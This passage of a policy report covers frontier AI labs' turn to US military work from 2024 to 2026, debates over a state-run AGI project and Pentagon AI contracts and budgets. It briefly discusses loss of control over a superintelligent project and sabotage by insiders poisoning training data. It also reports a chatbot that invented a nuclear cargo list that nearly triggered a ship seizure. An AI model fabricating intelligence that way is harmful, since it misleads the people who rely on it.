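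- Google sold cloud computing to governments, and its main competitors in that business, Amazon and Microsoft, had fewer qualms about military customers.

Labs probably did not take on military work mainly for the direct income. Even Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was capped at $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, and training frontier models cost far more than that. The government's goodwill on chips, power supplies and regulation could be worth much more to a lab than the contract.

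Company interest therefore explains these changes better than government pressure. The labs changed their rules before any official is known to have insisted on it, and they adopted the language of rivalry as they looked for defence customers. But companies can believe in a policy that they profit from. If Amodei and Hassabis were right that authoritarian governments might otherwise gain a dangerous lead in AI, refusing all military work would also have had a downside. Emelia Probasco of CSET supported the OpenAI and Anduril project on practical grounds in a Washington Post article, which CSET lists as *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

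### Generals on boards and executives in uniform

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command until that February. OpenAI said he would help protect its systems from increasingly sophisticated attackers. This was a plausible reason, since foreign spies might want to steal the company's models. Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA secrets in 2013, called the appointment a reason never to trust OpenAI.

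Nakasone no longer worked for the government and had one vote among eight directors. He joined the board five months after OpenAI deleted its military ban, so his appointment cannot explain that decision. He was on the board when OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, but his part in that agreement is not publicly known. OpenAI also hired Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, to lead its national security policy. In June 2025 Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

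The Army brought technology executives into its own ranks that month. It made four of them lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, a rank that career officers usually take more than 15 years to reach:

- Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer
- Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI

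They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on how to use commercial technology. The Army called their unit Detachment 201, after the code a web server sends when it has created something new.

Critics worried about conflicts of interest. Palantir was a large Army supplier, and Meta had announced two weeks earlier that it would develop headsets for soldiers with Anduril. The Army said the new officers would not work on projects that involved their employers. They could still learn what the Army wanted and shape how its leaders thought about AI, which may be useful to any supplier. Their commissions gave the Army no power to direct OpenAI or Meta, and probably gave the executives more influence over the Army than it gained over their companies. Eric Schmidt's place on the Defense Innovation Board raised much the same problem in 2016.

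### Europe

European governments were also drawing AI companies into defence, but with Russia as the main threat. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act justifies this on the grounds that EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. A system that also has civilian uses must still meet the Act's rules for those uses. Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, was a defence company from the start, so it had no military ban to drop. It supplies attack drones to Ukraine and says it works only with democracies. Mistral, France's leading frontier lab, started with mainly civilian customers. In February 2025, the month Google dropped its pledge, Mistral and Helsing agreed to develop AI models for defence together. In January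 2026 the French defence ministry announced an agreement that gave its armed forces access to Mistral's models on computers under French control. Fear of Russia and French officials' wish to depend less on American suppliers both drew Mistral into defence work.

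## Proposals for a state-run AI project, and the arguments against them, 2024 to 2026

The labs that took on defence work remained private companies and could still turn customers down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that this freedom would not last. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, which would do such work far better than people, by 2030.

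### Aschenbrenner's argument

His case has four steps:

1. AGI could arrive in about 2027. It would then automate AI research, and superintelligence would soon follow.
2. A country with a lead of a year or more in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage.
3. Private labs cannot keep their methods and models from Chinese spies.
4. Once officials understand all this, the government will take charge.

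The first three are empirical premises, and the fourth is a political forecast that events can also test. Aschenbrenner predicted government control and also defended it, because he thought no chief executive should command so powerful a weapon.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected to the first step, arguing that the date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Models have since improved quickly enough to make the timetable seem less far-fetched, though people still disagree about whether any system counts as AGI.

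*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay by Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, compared with at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if superintelligence squeezed decades of weapons research into a few years, even a short lead could give one side a similar advantage, perhaps over a nuclear power too.

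This premise is untested. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and trained its crews to use, many of them products of the offset strategy of the 1970s. As Ding argued about electricity, a lead in research becomes a lead in war only after factories and armies have adopted the new technology. Aschenbrenner's answer was that robots would build the factories, and that superhuman hacking could disable an enemy before the factories were built. The hacking argument is stronger because software doesn't have to be made in a factory.

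In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguished a model's weights, which a spy could copy as a single file, from "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries that make better models possible. He wrote that thousands of lab employees knew important secrets and that the labs did little to vet them. He predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest. He also cited the arrest of a Google engineer for stealing AI files. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026, but the files he stole concerned Google's chips and data centres, not the weights of a frontier model.

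*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can hardly check this, because successful spying leaves no public trace and a lab that discovers a spy has reasons not to disclose it.

Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead unless their secrets leaked, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek stole the method, and it published its own account of how it trained the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Guards and security clearances would not stop that kind of copying, because it uses the product the lab sells. China did come close, as Aschenbrenner feared, but perhaps in ways that a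 secure site would not have prevented.

Aschenbrenner described the fourth step in *The Project*. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He compared the change to March 2020, when a hesitant government responded to Covid by closing much of the country and spending more than 10 per cent of GDP. His deadline has not passed, but the main American labs were still separate private companies in autumn 2026.

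*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers a different precedent. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet the American government buys all three from private industry and is often not the largest customer. Nationalising these industries would be expensive, and the country has kept its military lead without doing so. The disagreement is about how quickly AI would strengthen a country. If it does so gradually, as electricity did, the state can remain a customer. If a lead of months could decide a war, it is hard to imagine any president leaving AI development to a company.

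*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such forecasts help to bring about what they predict. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how twentieth-century governments responded to threats to all of humanity. Sears found that governments often failed to remove these threats because they treated them as matters of national defence. On this view, an American who announces that a race has begun gives Chinese officials a reason to enter it. This is another case of the security dilemma, prompted by a published essay instead of a weapon. Readers' reactions could therefore make Aschenbrenner's forecast come true even if he was wrong about China's intentions, though the argument does not show that he was.

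### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea to Congress in November 2024. Congress had created the 12-member commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also recommended that Congress authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defense secretary give AI supplies the highest priority rating available for government orders.

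All 12 members approved the report, including Aaron Friedberg, who had explained in a history of the Cold War why Americans rejected plans for a much stronger central state. He voted on the report as a whole, with its 32 recommendations, so his vote is weak evidence of his view of this one.

The commission's plan was milder than its name suggested. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The commission's definition of AGI was unclear because it covered systems "as good as" people but also required them to surpass the best human minds at every task.

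Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission produced little evidence of a Chinese project. Its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes several kinds of state support for AI:

- the State Council's 2017 plan for AI
- a chip fund that had just raised $47.5 billion
- a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025
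- "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models

This was evidence of a large industrial policy, but not of a central programme to build AGI, a merger of Chinese labs or a secret site. The commission judged that the United States led in AI models, and it heard testimony that most of China's state investment funds fell short of their aims. It also called one of OpenAI's products "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The error suggests that few AI specialists checked the text, though it does not refute the commission's argument. Its strongest point was that China had run secret national programmes before, including one that led to an atomic bomb test in 1964.

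The original Manhattan Project also raced a rival that turned out to be far behind. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist is known to have left Los Alamos for that reason, and the American project continued. A programme started out of fear of a rival can therefore continue after the fear proves mistaken.

By 2026 the commission was paying more attention to a different Chinese strength, the use of open models in industry. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models need less computing power to deploy and that their use in Chinese factories produces valuable industrial data. China could therefore gain an advantage even if the United States succeeded in limiting the chips it uses for training. This argument is much closer to Ding's theory of diffusion than to the idea of a race for one decisive machine. A secret American laboratory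 would do little to counter such an advantage.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could determine military power, but argue that this makes a Manhattan Project for AI dangerous. Hendrycks runs an AI safety research group, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang then led Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert that any satellite could see. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and in danger along with everyone else if its builders lost control of the AI. Chinese leaders would therefore have good reason to stop it early, whichever outcome they expected.

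Rival states could begin with espionage and then bribe or blackmail insiders to spoil the training data. They might then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, and finally to missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not protect against hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

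The two-state game shows why a credible threat of sabotage could matter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, joint restraint is worth 3 to each state and militarising alone is worth 4. Suppose sabotage cuts that 4 to 0. If *p* is again the chance that the rival shows restraint, a state can expect:

- from staying civilian: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- from militarising: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

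Restraint is now the better choice whenever *p* is above one quarter. But sabotage does not help two states that have both already militarised, because neither gains by stopping alone.

The threat also has to be believable, which is harder with AI than with missiles. China would have to know how close an American project was to success, but the decisive advance might be an idea, or a training run in a data centre that looked like any other. Each side would also need to know what the other considered intolerable. And a missile strike on an American data centre could start the war the arrangement is meant to prevent.

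If fear of superintelligence is enough to justify an attack, a private lab is a target too. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe several corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects". A declared state project would probably provoke China more, since it would announce a national aim and put the chips in one place, but leaving the work to companies would not remove the risk of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also call for the government to track chips, help protect model weights and support chip factories at home, so their alternative would still give defence and intelligence agencies a good deal of influence over the industry.

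### One project or several

A single Western project would have fewer secrets to guard in fewer places. It could also end the race between American labs, which Aschenbrenner thought might push them to neglect safety. If the United States were two years ahead of China, one project could spend six months checking a dangerous model, whereas a lab that paused alone would fall behind its competitors.

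But a single project would also give attackers a single target, and merging rival companies could take more time than it saved. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, found it uncertain how a single project would affect security and the race with China. They leaned against centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would lack the checks that exist among several labs, where customers can switch to a competitor and rivals can expose a company that trains its model to serve its owner's political ends.

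Aschenbrenner had considered this objection. He thought a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American presidents for centuries. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. Yet in his essay on authoritarian states he warned that a "perfectly obedient" robotic army could free a dictator from any fear of a coup. An American president could command the same kind of army. If machines replace the officers who might refuse an order, the restraints Aschenbrenner relied on become much weaker, and a government project would put both the machines and the army under the president.

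Secrecy also makes safety research harder, because researchers need to examine the models. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes how strict security could make them wait for permission to run experiments or use certain tools, and might stop them from exporting results that revealed too much about the weights. Few could use the newest model to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. University researchers and foreign experts would probably have no access to the models. Aschenbrenner counted the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages, but the same threat could silence an employee who thought the model was unsafe.

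Some secrecy also protects safety, because anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Outside inspectors with security clearances could provide part of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents, but they would depend on the government for access, and the public would have to trust their conclusions.

### How AI differs from the Manhattan Project

| | Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945 | American frontier AI, 2024 to 2026 |
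|---|---|---|
| Factories | The government owned the main plants, and companies such as DuPont built and ran them | Companies own most of the data centres, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced chips |
| Civilian market | None for bombs, and none yet for nuclear power | Large, and the main reason investors pay for new models |
| Staff | Few nuclear physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, with a war as their reason to join | Few leading researchers, many of them foreign citizens, with very well-paid alternatives |
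| Secrecy | Hidden from the American public and from Germany, but not from Soviet spies | Satellites can see the data centres, and weights and ideas are easy to copy |

No atomic bomb industry existed in 1942, so the American government did not have to take one over. For a state-run AI project today, it would have to buy out the owners of data centres, compel them or build its own. It could not seize TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The project would also cost much more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would be about $120 billion in today's economy. Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster of computers to cost $1 trillion.

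Civilian customers help to pay for such machines, so a project that withdrew the best models from sale would lose income and the practical knowledge gained from wide use. Aschenbrenner saw the withdrawal as a delay, citing Boeing, which developed long-range bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. But AI already has a civilian market, and taking a product away from millions of customers would meet resistance that the makers of the first atomic bombs did not face.

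Staffing may be the hardest problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would deprive the project of many of its best people, some of whom might go to China, but officials would worry about spies if security officers admitted them. Researchers could also refuse to join, as Google engineers did over Project Maven, and a government has fewer ways to persuade them in peacetime than in war.

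Government control would make AI secrets harder to steal, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that it would prevent theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how Los Alamos, the town where scientists designed the bomb, appeared on no maps and how families travelled there under code names. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design to Moscow anyway, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a stolen model is ready to run. RAND points out that the ideas behind models are even harder to contain than the weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

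### Partial forms of state control

The government can take decisions away from a lab without owning it. The most direct tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president put national defence orders ahead of others. Priority orders are rated DX or DO, and a supplier must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary ones. If a factory had 1,000 chips and the government placed a DX order for 600, other customers would have to share the remaining 400. The commission wanted DX ratings for AI supplies. This could help a favoured lab as much as it constrained the others, since the government could direct the chips to its own contractors.

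*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the act to go much further, by compelling companies to accept contracts and by taking so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would create a state monopoly without nationalising any company. Courts might not allow it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, although he had not relied on this act. The rules on priority orders also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a lab could argue that a model without its usual limits is such a product. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

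How much influence an equity stake brings depends on its terms. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, without a seat on its board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its "golden share" in US Steel, acquired two months earlier, is tiny by comparison but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. A golden share in a lab could cover the sale of the company or the release of its weights. The government would then control those decisions, while private investors kept nearly all the profits.

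Security requirements look milder, and labs may welcome them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. Level 5, which would protect them against the most capable states, could take five years of research to reach. A single lab has little reason to adopt strict security, which would slow its work while competitors carried on. If a rule slowed every American lab by 10 per cent, none would lose ground to another, and Aschenbrenner thought the delay was worth accepting to keep Chinese spies out. But officials who grant clearances also decide who may work on a model, so a lab might remain legally independent and still need the state's permission to hire a researcher, open an office abroad or let an academic test its system.

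Under exclusive contracts, labs would stay in private hands, but the government would restrict who could buy their models. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are private companies, but they cannot sell a stealth aircraft to whomever they like. A lab could similarly reserve its most capable model for the government and sell weaker ones to the public. It could refuse such a deal at first, but refusing would be much harder after a few years, once its income, computers and staff were committed to secret work. *Situational Awareness* predicted something like this relationship, which makes Aschenbrenner's forecast hard to test, because there is no obvious point at which a heavily regulated contractor becomes a state project.

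### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It described a race for global technological dominance and directed the Energy Department to join the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one system. Researchers would use the system to train AI models for science and to build AI agents that could plan experiments and test hypotheses, in some cases with robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the system working on one of them.

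The mission has some links to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department descends from the agency that took over the project's plants, and it still runs Los Alamos and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The government owns the laboratories and much of the data, and the order calls for vetting users and protecting against spies. National security is one of the mission's aims, along with energy and scientific productivity.

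Genesis otherwise differs greatly from what Aschenbrenner or the commission described. The order sets no goal of building AGI and gives the department no power to merge labs, take their weights or stop them from training models. It also provided no money, so funding depended on Congress. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which could still sell to other customers. The agreements may make government scientists more dependent on the companies' models and chips, so the labs and the state could each influence the other. Genesis is also separate from the Pentagon's request to Congress for an "AI Arsenal".

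## Pentagon money, computing power and access, July 2025 to December 2026

While commentators argued over a national AI project, the Pentagon was buying from the labs through individual contracts. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Nine months later the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build its own AI infrastructure. The Pentagon quickly gave its staff access to commercial models, but by mid-November 2026 Congress had provided none of that money.

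### The July 2025 contracts

Each award allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, but it may spend far less. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI's award, which it had first announced in June.

The labs were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. The CDAO wanted these for fighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). It also expected the companies to learn through the awards what the armed forces needed, and so hoped to influence their products as well as buy them.

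Military staff could already use commercial models without these contracts. The Army ran a service that offered them to the major commands and the Joint Staff, and the Pentagon had built others into its data systems, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The contracts added the labs' own engineers, who could fit the models to military tasks. Google, which had decided in 2018 to give up similar work on Project Maven, was now willing to do it.

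The Pentagon also gained by having four suppliers, because it could compare their models and do without any one of them. The labs had some protection too, because the awards were too small for any of them to depend on.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and named seven "pace-setting projects", each required to have a single accountable leader and report progress monthly.

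| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to run battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it |
| Ender's Foundry | Better and faster combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence about foreign technology leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
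| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed deployments and more on changing pressure with measurable results |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get commercial AI models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Hegseth set short deadlines:

- **8 February (30 days):** every service, command and agency names at least three more projects to follow the first seven, and the services and agencies hand over catalogues of their data.
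- **10 March (60 days):** they submit plans for hiring AI specialists.
- **9 April (90 days):** the CDAO sets tests of "model objectivity" for choosing suppliers.
- **8 July (180 days):** the Pentagon's head of purchasing puts "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- **9 July (six months):** the seven projects give their first demonstrations.

Two standing orders also affected the labs. The Pentagon was to receive new models within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline would be a main criterion in future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that did not come from an Act of Congress. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant models behaving as intended, or offices agreeing on a plan. Either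 way, 30 days leaves little time to test a model before soldiers use it.

The order on contract language mattered most for the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had loosened their usage policies but kept some limits, or at least the right to judge individual projects. Hegseth now wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A lab could still decline to sell, but if it wanted the work it could no longer expect to attach its own conditions, and the standard clause left little room for compromise over one or two uses.

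Officials could answer that Congress and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and that no company should have a veto, but many limits on military AI come from the Pentagon's own policies. If a lab drops a restriction because a departmental rule already imposes the same limit, the Pentagon can later change that rule without asking the lab or Congress. The Barrier Removal Board existed to make such changes faster.

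The unclassified strategy calls military AI a race five times but names no rival country, though its classified annexes may mention China. Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries and that American companies' rapid progress was driving the race. His account fits the idea that armed forces adopt AI because it has become useful. Yet he also called the speed of learning and adoption "decisive" in the AI era, a belief that brings the two-state game close to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

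### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial AI models in a secure setting. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the only major model. Officials promised that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that ChatGPT was added on 31 August 2026, along with Grok, which a business called Starshield AI now supplies. Claude was not added, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over contract terms.

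The military version of ChatGPT lets users chat, upload files, organise projects and build custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon expected people to use it mainly for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work is much less directly tied to combat than Agent Network and the kill chain, and armed forces with no great-power rival would also want a tool for it.

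The platform reportedly had 1.3 million users in May 2026. By 2 July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That was about 30 per cent more than in May, and more than half of the people the platform was meant for. The number of users is a poor measure of how much work they do with it, since someone who logged in once may count the same as someone who uses it every day.

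Even routine use can have serious results. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that American commanders almost sent a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot used by an intelligence worker invented a cargo list that included nuclear weapons. If the account is right, a tool adopted partly to stay ahead of China nearly caused a confrontation with it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was one of those on GenAI.mil.

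For almost nine months, the Pentagon's main AI platform relied on Google. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. Hegseth's strategy had the same aim and required military AI systems to have standard connections, so that another company could replace a part without the original contractor's help. Such designs make a lab easier to replace, so it has less power to insist on conditions.

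### Classified networks

The Pentagon sorts cloud computing systems into "Impact Levels" according to the data they may hold.

| Impact Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Unclassified data that needs protection, such as personnel or medical records |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including some from national security systems |
| 6 | Classified data up to secret |

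The three models on GenAI.mil had clearance for Level 5 in August 2026, although Hegseth's strategy called for models at all classification levels. Officials sometimes call networks for top-secret data Level 7. The Pentagon was pursuing the higher levels separately, and in May it had announced agreements with several companies to put their technology on classified networks.

To reach a classified network, a supplier needs staff with security clearances and a data centre approved for secret work. Engineers copy the model onto computers there that are cut off from the public internet. Assessors then test the system for weaknesses, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and sign an "authorization to operate". Another part of the military may insist on repeating much of this before it uses the same system.

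The Pentagon has reportedly cut the time it takes to admit a new AI supplier from 18 months or more to less than three. In his strategy, Hegseth told officials to accept one another's authorisations quickly, which would remove repeated work without weakening the first check. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and cuts there could leave faults undiscovered. Either change could shorten the wait, so an average waiting time doesn't show whether checks have become weaker.

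The figure also depends on the starting date used. A lab that installs its model in a data centre Amazon or Microsoft already runs for secret work can skip years of construction and approvals, much as Anthropic did when it supplied Claude through Palantir. ChatGPT was slower to reach GenAI.mil, even though that platform handles only unclassified data. The Pentagon said in February 2026 that it was adding the model, and staff waited more than six months for it. Contract negotiations may explain some of the delay.

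Faster admission weakens each lab's bargaining position, because the Pentagon can bring in a replacement within months. It also means the public and the lab's uncleared staff lose sight of the work sooner.

### What the "AI Arsenal" request contains

Most of this software ran on cloud companies' computers, but in April 2026 the Pentagon proposed to buy its own. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", divided among three budget lines.

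| Budget line | Request | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for the defense secretary's office | $29.5 billion | 64% | The "AI Arsenal": secure data centres, with their first chips and supercomputers |
| Operations of the Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | 27% | Operating costs at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks |
| Equipment for the same agency | $4.2 billion | 9% | Further AI infrastructure |

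Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* uses the name "AI Arsenal" for the full $46 billion, but the Pentagon's purchasing documents use it for the $29.5 billion. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the $29.5 billion would pay for hardened data centres at several sites and for the graphics processing units (GPUs) inside them, the chips used to train and run AI models. The buildings would meet the security standard for intelligence too sensitive for ordinary secret networks.

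The wider $46 billion plan includes regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some beside the military's major commands, and computers in containers that units could take into the field. It also mentions a "strategic training core". If this means training AI models, the Pentagon could eventually develop some of its own, although it would still need researchers as good as the labs'.

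The government would not own all of the "sovereign" infrastructure. The budget overview describes it as government-owned but also sets aside money for facilities that contractors would own and run. It doesn't give the split between the two.

The Pentagon also requested AI money beyond the $46 billion. It asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified, and $500 million more for the pace-setting projects. Greenberg Traurig lists three further items: $6.8 billion to build AI into existing systems, $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for research. Its total, including military command networks, is $58.5 billion. The Pentagon wanted to spend about 20 times as much on computing infrastructure as on AI research.

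Officials gave mainly practical reasons. The Pentagon had been buying GPUs in scattered clusters, which it called inefficient and too expensive to sustain, and it expected bulk buying to lower prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes an official as saying the computers would also build "the strategic advantage we need". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* links the timing to China's military AI, but the Pentagon's justification for the AI Arsenal does not mention China. An agency that hopes to expand has reason to make the same case for efficiency, so readers cannot tell from the documents whether the Pentagon was acting from bureaucratic interest or a real need to consolidate computing.

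Owning the computers would strengthen the Pentagon's position with the labs. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it and can switch it off. On the Pentagon's machines, the lab would probably have to install a copy that it could not monitor or withdraw without the Pentagon's cooperation. Its main remaining leverage would be to withhold the next version. That could still do some damage, because Hegseth's strategy rules out relying on models that are "months or years old".

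### How large the request is

Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital investment for 2026. The Pentagon's $46 billion request is about 6 per cent of that. This overstates the Pentagon's share, because Greenberg Traurig describes the request as a multi-year investment, while the companies' total covers one year, and $12.3 billion of the request is for operations rather than capital investment. The other $33.7 billion is under 5 per cent of the companies' planned spending. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, which lowers the share slightly further.

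Even if Congress approved the full $46 billion, the Pentagon could not regain the central role in AI that it had in the 1980s, because chipmakers and builders would still plan mainly around commercial customers.

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks for $1.2 billion for a civilian programme, the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would help to deploy AI supercomputers. The Pentagon's request is 38 times as large. The Department of Energy also pays for supercomputers from other accounts, so the true gap between the departments is smaller.

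The Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government. If it did, civilian agencies could come to depend on the Pentagon's machines, and the Pentagon could decide whose work came first in a crisis. That would give the Pentagon more influence within government, even though the labs kept most of the country's computing power. The Pentagon might also use another department's computers, since Hegseth's strategy included plans to use the computing platform that the Energy Department was developing for the Genesis Mission.

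### The request in Congress

American defence money usually comes from an annual bill that the appropriations committees write. The bill normally needs 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested about $1.1 trillion through this bill and another $350 billion as mandatory spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). All $46 billion for AI infrastructure was in the mandatory part, which depended on budget reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority.

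Republicans had already used reconciliation in 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion, and Hegseth's strategy drew on some of it. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation suited large, one-time investments. A new data centre is arguably one of those, but its electricity bills continue and its chips go out of date within a few years. The defense secretary's office wanted $30.7 billion in 2027 for the equipment line that would pay for the AI Arsenal, but planned to spend less than $450 million a year on that line from 2028 to 2031. Money to replace the chips would have to come from another account or a later request.

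By summer the plan was in trouble. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that leading Republicans on the appropriations committees had discouraged talk of another reconciliation bill. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was also draining the accounts that pay for training, maintenance and most military software. On 24 June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money but set none of it aside for AI software, although it had issued two directives that month ordering agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from the funding he recommends. Still, the war was using up money that the Pentagon might have spent on preparing for a conflict with a great power.

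MeriTalk reported that House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". They wanted annual bills to cover recurring purchases because a reconciliation package has its own timetable, involves other committees and may never pass.

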